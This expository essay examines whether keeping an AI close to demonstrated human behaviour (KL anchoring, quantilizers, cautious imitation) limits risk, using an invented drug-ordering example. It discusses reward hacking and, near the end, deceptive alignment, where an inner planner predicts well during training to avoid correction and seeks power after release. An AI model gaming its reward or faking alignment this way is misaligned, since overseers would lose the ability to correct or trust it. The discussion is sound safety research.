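# Whether closeness to demonstrated human behaviour is a meaningful safety property

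## What it means to stay close to human behaviour

Some methods train an AI system to earn a high score while penalising it for actions that people would be unlikely to take. The penalty comes from a second model, trained on records of human behaviour to estimate how likely a person would be to take a given action. Researchers use this to stop simulated cars from driving in ways that no human driver would, and chatbot developers use a similar method. Sometimes the aim is only realistic traffic or fluent text, but people often propose the penalty as a safety measure, reasoning that a system that stays close to human behaviour will avoid the worst outcomes. Researchers disagree about how much safety it provides.

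A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. It can describe a person's habits or a trained system's behaviour. A *demonstrator* is a person whose recorded actions serve as training data, such as a driver whose car keeps logs.

### Learning from demonstrations

A *behaviour model* is a model trained to predict what the demonstrators would do next. The simplest way to build one is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats as ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. Another textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), describes the procedure. Developers collect demonstrations, for example from a human operator's logs, and choose the form of the model. They then choose a loss function, which measures the gap between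 the model's predictions and the recorded actions, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

A common loss function adds up the *surprisal* of the recorded actions:

surprisal of a = −ln π₀(a)

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the behaviour model gives to action a in the current situation, ln is the natural logarithm, and surprisal is measured in nats. An action with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that minimise the total surprisal of the actions people took. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, fitted a model to 30 minutes of driving logs and then froze it so that later training could not change its estimate of how people drive.

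In familiar situations, a system that draws its actions from a behaviour model imitates the demonstrators and makes their mistakes at roughly the rate they do. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* names covariate shift as a main obstacle to trusting cloned policies. The system drifts into situations unlike those in its training data, where its predictions have little support. A behaviour model can therefore differ from the people it describes, but we will assume for now that it matches them.

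### Why the reward is usually a proxy

Imitation doesn't train a system to do better than its demonstrators. Designers who want it to do better add a reward, a number that scores actions or their results, and train the system to increase it. This score is the *proxy reward*, and it almost never matches the *true reward*, which is what the designers want.

Part of the problem is that people cannot write down everything they care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to balance arrival time against comfort, traffic law and much else that is hard to measure. The paper also studies a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars travel among many human drivers. The true goal was a short total commute, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes,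 so a sensible designer might choose it as the proxy. But when the researchers trained a policy to maximise speed, the correlation broke down, and commutes became worse than under the ordinary driving policy they had started with. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward.

Developers also use proxies because of cost. A physician can judge whether a drafted clinical note is sound, but consulting physicians millions of times during training would be too expensive, so developers use a language model as the judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a judge can agree with the experts on typical notes and still overrate a few rare ones. In the paper's simplified model, a good output is worth 0 and a bad one is worth −1, but the judge scores the bad one higher. If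 it does so by a margin of 1, and one output in a thousand is bad, the judge's average squared error is only 0.004, and the judge would probably pass a spot check on typical outputs. But a model trained only to maximise the judge's score will produce a bad output every time.

In both cases, the proxy is reliable where behaviour is common and unreliable where it is rare. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* offers a reason to expect this. A designer may forget to penalise a rare failure, but should not leave out mistakes they make all the time. If so, human behaviour carries information that the reward lacks, and it makes sense to train on both. The assumption is plausible for failures that people notice, but weaker for bad habits so normal that nobody thinks to write them down.

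### The drug-ordering example

Suppose a hospital trains a system to place drug orders, and four orders are possible for one kind of patient. Training keeps the system close to a *reference policy*, which here is a behaviour model that perfectly predicts what the hospital's clinicians do. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Order | Reference probability | Harm | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
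| A: ordinary correct order | 0.94 | 0 | 5 |
| B: familiar shortcut that skips a check | 0.05 | 1 | 8 |
| C: unusual but better plan | 0.0099 | 0 | 7 |
| D: disastrous order | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 10 |

The clinicians' expected harm per order is 0.05 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.15. Two thirds of it comes from an order they place one time in ten thousand.

The proxy can be pictured as a score that rewards quick orders and good predicted recovery but omits whatever makes D dangerous. It correctly ranks the better plan C above the ordinary order A, a difference the harm column does not show because it counts only damage. But it also rewards the shortcut, and it ranks the disastrous D highest. A system that only maximises the proxy picks D every time, with a harm of 1,000, about 6,700 times the clinicians' average. Anchoring is of interest because it might help when the designers do not know about D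 and so cannot forbid it.

### Joining the two

*Anchoring* means penalising or limiting a system's departure from a reference policy. The standard penalty is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which for a single situation is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

where π is the system's policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and the sum runs over all actions a. In words, it is the average, over the system's own actions, of the logarithm of how much likelier they are under its policy than under the reference policy. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. For a system that always takes one action, it equals that action's surprisal. For a system that spreads its choices, it equals their average surprisal minus the entropy of the system's policy, a measure of how widely the choices spread.

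Without that last term, designers would be penalising average surprisal alone. Each action would have a fixed net value, its reward minus a multiple of its surprisal, and the best policy would always choose the action with the highest value. *when to use quantilization* objects to mixing rewards with log-probabilities for this reason, since such systems still tend to settle on one fixed action, which may be the one with the hidden flaw. KL divergence also penalises concentrating probability on a few actions. Designers sometimes use both penalties. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers with a KL penalty and an extra reward equal to minus each action's surprisal.

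Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the usual training objective as expected proxy reward minus a multiple of the divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The proxy reward of action a is r(a). The positive number β sets the price of departure, that is, how much extra reward a system must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. The policy that maximises J has an exact form:

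π⋆(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(a) = β[ln π⋆(a) − ln π₀(a) + ln Z]. Putting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest exactly when π equals π⋆. Dymetman (2026) derives the result similarly in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory and statistical physics, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

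In the formula, anchored training reweights human behaviour by multiplying each action's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If one action scores a point more than another, training multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged. A β close to zero gives the pure maximiser, restricted to actions with a nonzero reference probability, because an action that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its score.

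How much protection this gives depends heavily on β. In the earlier example of the language-model judge, suppose bad outputs start at one in a thousand and have an undeserved advantage of one point. Anchored training raises their share from 0.1 per cent to 0.27 per cent at β = 1, and to 96 per cent at β = 0.1. The objective has the same form in both cases, so knowing only that a system is "KL-anchored" is very little evidence about its safety.

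Cornelisse and colleagues tested this combination in simulated driving. They rewarded cars for reaching a destination and penalised them for colliding or leaving the road, a proxy that a car could in principle satisfy by driving in reverse. Among replayed human traffic, cars trained on the reward alone caused collisions in 2.1 per cent of runs. Adding the anchor, fitted to half an hour of driving logs, cut this to 0.7 per cent, while a separate imitation-learning system trained on the same half hour reached 12.5 per cent. The gain is real but narrow, since the replayed vehicles could not react to the trained car and the anchored cars left the road more often (1.4 per cent against 0.6). The anchor's penalty also ran in the opposite direction, averaging over the behaviour model's actions instead of the system's.

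For chatbots, the reference policy is often an earlier version of the same model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually use the model they have after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and that they add the KL penalty because a system that only maximises a learned reward may exploit the reward's errors. This reference resembles people only as far as its training text does. Not all training methods use the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it a key ingredient of training from human feedback but reports arguments for dropping it when models learn reasoning from checkable answers. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent method, sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero.

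### Two claims about safety

The claim that closeness to humans is safe can mean two things. The *absolute claim* is that human-like behaviour is itself safe. The *comparative claim* is that a system kept close to human behaviour cannot be much worse than the humans are. In the drug-ordering example, the absolute claim requires that an expected harm of 0.15 per order be acceptable. The comparative claim requires only that the system's expected harm stay within some modest multiple of 0.15, so it could be true even in a hospital whose clinicians were dangerous.

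*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends the absolute claim for one extreme kind of harm. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that seized control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person. This argument does not imply that imitators order drugs carefully, and it covers only systems that do nothing but imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) warns that a reward-seeking system anchored to an imitator may behave very differently. Even there, the demonstrators only need to be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes that the designers fear.

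The comparative claim is clearest in work on quantilizers, systems that sample from the best-scoring fraction of the reference policy's actions instead of taking the single best. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, summarises a proof by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that sampling from the top tenth causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the reference policy. If the reference policy is human behaviour, the limit is ten times the average harm that people already do.

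### Where the disagreement lies

Defenders of anchoring hold that staying close to human behaviour limits how much a system can multiply the risk that people already pose. Cohen and Hutter make the stronger but narrower claim that imitation rules out catastrophes that people do not cause. Critics reply that typical behaviour can still be harmful. The objective contains a reference probability and a proxy score but no term for harm, so the familiar shortcut B starts with five times the probability of the better plan C.

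Part of the dispute is about facts. A modest multiple of the demonstrators' risk may be tolerable if they rarely do anything dangerous, but it may not be if they often do. It also matters whether a learned model gives low probability to things that real people would refuse to do. Other questions concern design. Alternatives to KL divergence include chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily, and penalties on occupancy measures, which record where a policy leads over a whole course of action. Any penalty strong enough to keep a system away from D may also keep it away from C, the kind of improvement the hospital wanted the system for.

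## The case that closeness limits risk

Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers offers the clearest defence of the comparative claim, because the limit on their harm has a short proof. MIRI illustrates the need for them with a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's proposal keeps the flawed proxy reward but limits how far the system can go in pursuing it.

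### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer takes a reference policy, a proxy reward and a leniency q between 0 and 1. It ranks the available actions from highest to lowest expected proxy reward, then goes down the list, adding up their probabilities under the reference policy until the total reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q is counted. The quantilizer then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their counted probabilities.

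The size of the slice is the total probability that the reference policy assigns to the actions in it. Millions of strange trades may score well, but if they make up only one in a million of the trades human traders make, they fill at most a hundred-thousandth of the slice at q = 0.1. At q = 1, the slice contains everything, and the quantilizer imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the reference policy might take.

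### The proof

Write t(a) for the part of action a's reference probability that falls inside the slice. It cannot be larger than π₀(a), the whole of that probability, and the parts add up to q. To turn them into probabilities that add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q:

Q(a) = t(a) / q ≤ π₀(a) / q

So no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the reference policy. Now let h(a) be the expected harm of action a, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

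Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a) h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the reference policy's. That completes the proof.

The proof requires only that h is not negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Designers don't have to specify h, estimate it or know which actions are harmful. The limit holds even if the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest, which is the case designers have most reason to fear. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends the idea to sequences of decisions, assumes an unknown cost that is never negative and whose average under the reference policy stays within a fixed limit.

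Because h can be any non-negative function, the same proof covers every kind of harm. Setting h to 1 for a particular event and 0 for everything else shows that if the reference policy causes the event with probability p, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most p/q. MIRI uses this bound to answer an old objection to systems that aim for "good enough" instead of "best", which is that such a system might build a maximiser to do the job, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. If people would do this one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most one time in a hundred thousand.

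Using the same h(a) on both sides assumes that an action does the same expected harm whoever takes it. Suppose pharmacists query odd orders from junior doctors but approve odd orders from software without question. The disastrous order then does more expected harm when the software places it, so the clinicians' record understates the risk.

### In what sense the quantilizer is optimal

Many policies never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. The reference policy is itself one of them, but it offers no improvement in proxy reward. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy reward of any policy that keeps expected harm to at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the harm function.

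The first step of the argument is to show that any policy with this guarantee must respect the limit on each action separately. Suppose a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. If all the harm came from that action, the policy's expected harm would also be more than 1/q times the reference policy's. The guarantee would then fail for that harm function, which the designers cannot rule out.

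The quantilizer is the policy that earns the most proxy reward within this limit, which caps the probability of each action at π₀(a)/q. It gives the best-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

"Optimal" here refers to the proxy reward and assumes that designers know nothing about harm. Designers who know something about it can do better, for example by forbidding actions they know are dangerous and quantilizing over the rest.

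### The drug-ordering example at q = 0.1

The hospital's proxy ranks the disastrous order D highest, followed by the shortcut B, the better plan C and the ordinary order A. At q = 0.1, no order can become more than ten times as likely as it was, so the probability of D can rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, B from 0.05 to 0.5, and C from 0.0099 to 0.099. These add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for A.

| Leniency q | A: ordinary | B: shortcut | C: better plan | D: disaster | Expected harm | Limit (0.15/q) |
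|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 10.99 | 15 |

The expected harm at q = 0.1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.5. This equals the limit because both harmful orders are entirely inside the slice and so become ten times as likely. At q = 0.01, only part of the shortcut fits in the slice, so the harm is a little below the limit.

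Taylor's argument holds for the disaster, order D. The 0.1-quantilizer places it one time in a thousand, whereas a maximiser would place it every time. In return, the average proxy score rises from 5.17 to 6.70.

Clinicians take the shortcut of skipping the check in 5 per cent of orders, but the quantilizer takes it in half of them. The limit allows this tenfold increase, so the result is consistent with the theorem. A very rare action remains rare after a tenfold increase, but a common bad habit can become the most likely thing the system does. The hospital could tolerate the rare action but would probably switch the system off because of the common one. If the system's designers knew about the shortcut and forbade it, the same limits would give A a probability of 0.9, and the expected harm would fall to 1.0, all of it from D.

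Lowering q does not make the quantilizer much more likely to choose the better plan either. At q = 0.01 it never chooses C, because D and the shortcut rank higher and make up the entire top 1%.

### Why drawing at random helps

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defends drawing at random from a slice that contains a disaster by comparing it with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most input orders and very slow on a few. Shuffling the items first makes a slow run unlikely when they might arrive in one of the bad orders, though it doesn't help if their order is already random. Errors in a reward resemble the bad orders because a maximiser picks the option with the highest score, and that score is likely to come from an error that inflates it.

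"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes a quantilizer that uses no human demonstrators. The agent explores every state of its environment, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the theorem assumes that high true rewards are common: for any value in that range, the share of states with a true reward below it is no larger than the value itself, so at most half have one below 0.5. If the observed reward is wrong in at most 0.1 per cent of states, the best threshold is about 0.97, and at least 3.2 per cent of states pass it. Even if every faulty state passes, the agent has at most about a 3.2 per cent chance of picking one. Its average true reward is at most about 0.06 below an ideal agent's, whereas agents that maximise observed reward can lose nearly all the true reward under the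 same assumptions.

Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small grid. One faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the faulty tile, so its observed reward averaged about 0.92 while its true reward was between 0.01 and 0.03. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents had a similar observed reward but a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Their true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38 when there was only one goal tile. Results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that draws a tile and then stays on it.

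These were toy experiments, but the difference between one goal tile and four suggests that randomising protects a system when good high-scoring options outweigh bad ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomising among many high-scoring policies doesn't help if they all collect their reward from the same faulty state.

A human reference policy is one way to weight actions correctly. Without it, every action would count equally, and there may be far more dangerous drug combinations to order than sensible ones. Clinicians' habits put nearly all the weight on a few orders that mostly work. Where a habit is bad, as with the shortcut, they put the weight on bad actions.

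### When the reward leaves out good things too

The assumption that harm, h, is never negative may not hold, because h has to cover everything the proxy reward leaves out, and some of that may be good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens when h can be negative.

Carey writes the true reward as U + I, where U is the explicit reward that the designers wrote down and I is the implicit reward that they did not. Nothing useful follows if I can be anything, so Carey requires the demonstrations to be *k-adequate*, meaning that the average of I over the demonstrators' actions is at least −k. This condition quantifies the assumption that designers do not forget mistakes they often make themselves. In the drug-ordering example, I is minus the harm, and the clinicians' demonstrations are 0.15-adequate.

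If I is never positive, this is Taylor's setting, and a quantilizer's true reward is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. The formula also helps to choose q. Suppose one point of harm cancels one point of proxy score. Pure imitation then guarantees 5.17 − 0.15 = 5.02, and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 6.70 − 1.5 = 5.20. The best guarantee is 5.34, at q = 0.06, where the ordinary order drops out of the slice. But if the clinicians' average harm were 0.30, imitation would guarantee 4.87 and the 0.1-quantilizer only 3.70, and no value of q would beat imitation. So even where the theorem applies, departing from human behaviour is only worthwhile if the proxy reward rises faster than the possible harm. Carey's LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* concludes that imitation is best for many reward functions, and that quantilizing is better when some fairly common actions score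 much higher than average.

Now suppose that I can be positive, up to some limit c. The guaranteed value of the implicit reward becomes

−k/q − c(1 − q)/q

The new term appears because demonstrators may make up for occasional disasters with unrecorded benefits, and a quantilizer can multiply the disasters while losing the benefits. Suppose instead that each ordinary order A brings an unrecorded benefit of 1, perhaps because it triggers a pharmacist's review, while D does 9,400 points of harm and B and C stay at zero. The clinicians gain 0.94 × 1 and lose 0.0001 × 9,400, so they break even, and their demonstrations are 0-adequate. The 0.1-quantilizer gains 0.4 and loses 9.4, for a net loss of 9 points per order, which is the loss the formula gives for k = 0 and c = 1.

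If both numbers are a thousand times larger, the clinicians still break even, but the quantilizer loses 9,000. If the unrecorded benefits have no upper limit, the possible loss has none either, so the guarantee requires an upper limit on I. MIRI reports that Taylor had noticed a version of this problem, which is that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

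Carey then compared quantilizing with the two extremes, pure imitation and pure optimisation, under other assumptions about I.

If hidden losses have a limit c but hidden benefits do not, either pure optimisation or pure imitation gives the best guarantee. An optimiser is guaranteed the highest available explicit reward minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed the demonstrators' average explicit reward minus k. For the hospital these are 10 − c and 5.02, so optimisation has the better guarantee only if no order can carry a hidden loss of more than about 5 points. Carey proves the general result by splitting any other policy into a part that copies the demonstrators and a part that does not. The policy's worst-case reward is at most a weighted average of the two guarantees, so it cannot exceed the better one.

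If there is no limit on losses or benefits, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The first action may cause a huge loss and the second a huge benefit. These can balance out for the demonstrators but leave the policy with a ruinous net loss, however small the difference in behaviour.

Which assumption is realistic depends on the task. In *when to use quantilization*, Carey rejects a limit on losses as unrealistic for AI systems in general, and suggests that neither losses nor benefits have a limit when the task is fully general and autonomous. Quantilizers would then have no guarantee in the case that worries people most. They look more promising for narrow tasks, where human actions rarely have enormous hidden benefits and a modest improvement on human performance is enough. Ordering drugs might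 be such a task, but running a company probably isn't, since a few ordinary-looking decisions may account for most of the company's success.

### Three experiments from 2019

Carey also ran one of the first tests of quantilizers on human demonstrations, in three simple simulated tasks that each had a proxy reward a system could exploit.

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible. The proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 runs by playing the game by hand.
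- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward. The proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle, which goes with good performance in human players' runs. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely and collect points. An existing collection of human play supplied 380 runs.

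To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward and trained a behaviour model on the best fraction q of them. Carey compared the quantilizer with a behaviour model trained on all the runs and with a reinforcement learning system that maximised the proxy.

The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. All three earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward in every task.

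The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation than against the maximisers. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. At larger values of q in Hopper they did about as well as imitation, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse. Most of their advantage over the maximisers therefore came from copying people, and selecting the best-scoring people helped in only one of the three tasks.

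The results also did not follow the theory. Only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, because its hidden penalty could never be positive, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper, which had no guarantee. Carey notes that the theorem is about an exact quantilizer, whereas the experiments used approximations trained on a limited number of runs. These approximations could be rough, because the best hundredth of 3,835 runs is 38 runs and the best hundredth of 380 is only about four, which is very little to train a game-playing network on. The experiments show that the method can work, but with five repetitions per setting and networks that are small by today's standards, they give little evidence of how often it would.

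### Later methods that limit the same ratio

In December 2024, LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* still described the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Since then, researchers have built working systems based on the central inequality in Taylor's proof, usually without ranking actions and sampling from the top slice.

In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) train a policy for a new task while forbidding it to make any action more than α times as likely as a "safe" base policy would. Whenever the trained policy breaks this limit, their method replaces it with the nearest policy within the limit. For a single action, the probability of breaking a safety rule is then at most α times the base policy's, so α corresponds to 1/q. Over a sequence of actions, the factors multiply. As in Taylor's proof, nobody needs to know how the environment works or which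 actions are unsafe for the bound to hold.

Taylor's theorem leaves designers to choose q. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead let the user set an acceptable level of risk, and calculate from it how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They record which of the safe policy's actions broke a constraint, then weight each record by how likely the new policy is to take that action relative to the safe policy. This estimates the new policy's risk before deployment. The method starts near the safe policy and loosens the limit for as long as every policy it has checked stays within the user's tolerance, with a margin for the limited data. They tested it on tasks that included designing biological molecules. The guarantee covers losses with a known maximum, so it suits constraints that an action either breaks or doesn't.

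The reference can be a group of models instead of a single policy. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine several AI models without knowing which, if any, are malicious. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It is likely to accept the output if the models agree on how probable that output is, and unlikely to if only a few of them would produce it. After R rejected attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of producing any particular output in one attempt equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, where s is the number of models the user hopes are safe. Over R attempts, the chance is at most R times that average. Adding these bounds over any set of unsafe outputs shows that the risk of producing one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. As with h in Taylor's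 proof, the bound holds without anyone having to define the unsafe set.

### The reference policy must already be safe

None of these proofs requires the reference policy to be human. Taylor's theorem holds equally well if the reference policy is older software or picks actions at random. Human behaviour matters to the argument only if people's expected harm is small enough that ten or a hundred times as much would still be acceptable. Kalai and colleagues say their own method gives a meaningful guarantee only if the safe models' risk is far below 1/R. They think this is a reasonable assumption for deliberate sabotage, such as hiding a secret message in an image, which a safe model should almost never commit. The assumption is much less reasonable for ordinary carelessness.

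Cloete and colleagues test the base policy's safety by running it N times and counting the violations. If there are none, they can be confident that the violation rate is below ε, because if it were ε or higher, the chance of seeing none would be at most (1 − ε)^N. In the hospital example, designers who want a 0.1-quantilizer to place order D no more than once in a thousand orders must first establish that clinicians place it no more than once in ten thousand. At 95 per cent confidence, that takes about 30,000 consecutive orders without a disaster, and someone must be able to recognise a disaster in the records.

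The proof doesn't require knowing the harm function h, but judging whether its conclusion is good enough requires at least a rough estimate of how much harm people do. For example, if the clinicians placed order D one time in a hundred, the same quantilizer could place it one time in ten without breaking the limit.

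## The case that imitation rules out catastrophe

Human behaviour is a much safer reference for some harms than for others. A perfect imitator of the hospital's clinicians would place the disastrous order D one time in ten thousand, as they do. But none of those clinicians has ever tried to seize control of the world. Some researchers therefore think that human-likeness matters most for preventing extreme harms, which people never or almost never cause.

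Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, 2021) explain why near-zero rates deserve special care. People live with one-in-ten risks, but they keep most devastating events below 1 per cent. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent should therefore worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent. If people never let something happen, they may have a very good reason, and a system that copies them benefits from that reason even if its designers never thought of it.

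This case covers only pure imitation. It doesn't apply to the leading chatbots, which Cohen and colleagues describe in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* as reward-seekers kept close to a predictor.

### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter's argument rests on two facts: nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, and very few people who did would let it die out. Training an imitator means finding and reducing the ways it differs from people, so a more advanced imitator should be less likely to take control of humanity, or to let it die out if it did. A long-term reward-seeker instead becomes more dangerous as it grows more competent, because it gets better at pursuing a goal that nobody checked for human-likeness.

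Cohen and Hutter conclude that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction, who has to explain, step by step, how training to resemble people produced something so unlike them. They also want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without placing the same restrictions on imitators.

### A cautious imitator

The 2021 paper proves a theorem about one kind of imitator, which learns while it acts and can ask its demonstrator for help. The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and reweights them whenever the demonstrator acts. It uses only the models whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with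 the remaining probability.

Suppose the drug-ordering system takes two models seriously, and the first is correct.

| Order | Model 1 (correct) | Model 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: shortcut | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| C: better plan | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| D: disaster | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

The system acts alone 96 per cent of the time and asks a clinician the other 4 per cent. Because the correct model is on the list, the lowest probability that any listed model assigns to D cannot exceed the true one. The total probability of D, including the times a clinician places it, is 0.000104. A system that relied on Model 2 would place D a hundred times as often as the clinicians do.

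The theorem extends this to long sequences of actions in a world that never resets. If an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts, and the imitator asks for help less often over time. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of recommendations, and no client quit.

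The guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests. It requires one candidate model to be exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Even if one is, with four possible actions, an initial weight of 0.1 on the correct model, and α = 0.01, the theorem allows up to a 10 per cent chance that the correct model drops off the list, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. If the model stays on the list, the upper limit for a single decision is still above 1, and therefore useless, unless the demonstrator's own probability is below about one in 10^435. The theorem shows that the idea is coherent but can't yet be used to certify a real system, though Cohen and colleagues think a tighter bound may exist.

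### Does imitating a planner produce a planner?

Most of the six counter-arguments that Cohen and Hutter discuss involve something inside the imitator that pursues its own goals. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) gives a reason to expect this. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something close to their planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly. A person might plan only a few years ahead, or want only so much of something, while the model learns to plan without those limits. Such a planner would probably seek power and resources, because they help with almost any goal.

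In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would". If the records from some situation fit both rules, the imitator may learn the simpler one, and the best way to achieve a goal may be to take control of everything that could interfere with it.

They reply that a model has to fit all of its records. A rule under which people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than one under which they always act like people. The problem could return if every record showed perfect planning, but nobody could assemble such a collection, because people can't reliably recognise a perfect plan. They add that no human record shows the dangerous kind of planning. For example, someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world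 to make sure it gets published.

Cohen had already made this point in Bayesian terms in a discussion with Krueger under his own LessWrong post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). The hypothesis that the demonstrators are all-out planners predicts actions that people don't take, so the records should quickly rule it out. Suppose it starts out a million times as plausible as the human-like hypothesis because it is simpler, but assigns each recorded action half the probability that the human-like one does. Each action then halves its lead, which is gone after 20 actions.

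Krueger called this a very good argument, but doubted that neural networks learn like Bayesian predictors. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between. The problem seems manageable if the model only predicts stored records during that time and cannot act on anything.

I think the harder case is a limit that rarely makes a difference.

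A planner that looks ten years ahead and one that looks ahead forever may place the same drug orders. If they do, we can't tell the two planners apart by looking at ordinary records, however many we have. They would behave differently only when they had a real chance of gaining lasting power, and the records contain few situations like that.

### Could an imitator be biding its time?

Another of the six arguments adapts work on "deceptive alignment" by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Suppose an imitating network develops an internal planner with its own goal, and this planner understands that it is in training and that bad predictions would change its parameters. It would predict human actions accurately to protect itself, then pursue its goal after release. Its training records would look just like those of an honest imitator.

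Cohen and Hutter first question why the planner would understand its situation. Training favours a planner inside the network only if it helps predict the next human action, and it can do that without knowing that anything happens afterwards. Beliefs about a later release add complexity without improving accuracy. This reply is less convincing for language models, whose training text can include descriptions of how developers train and release them.

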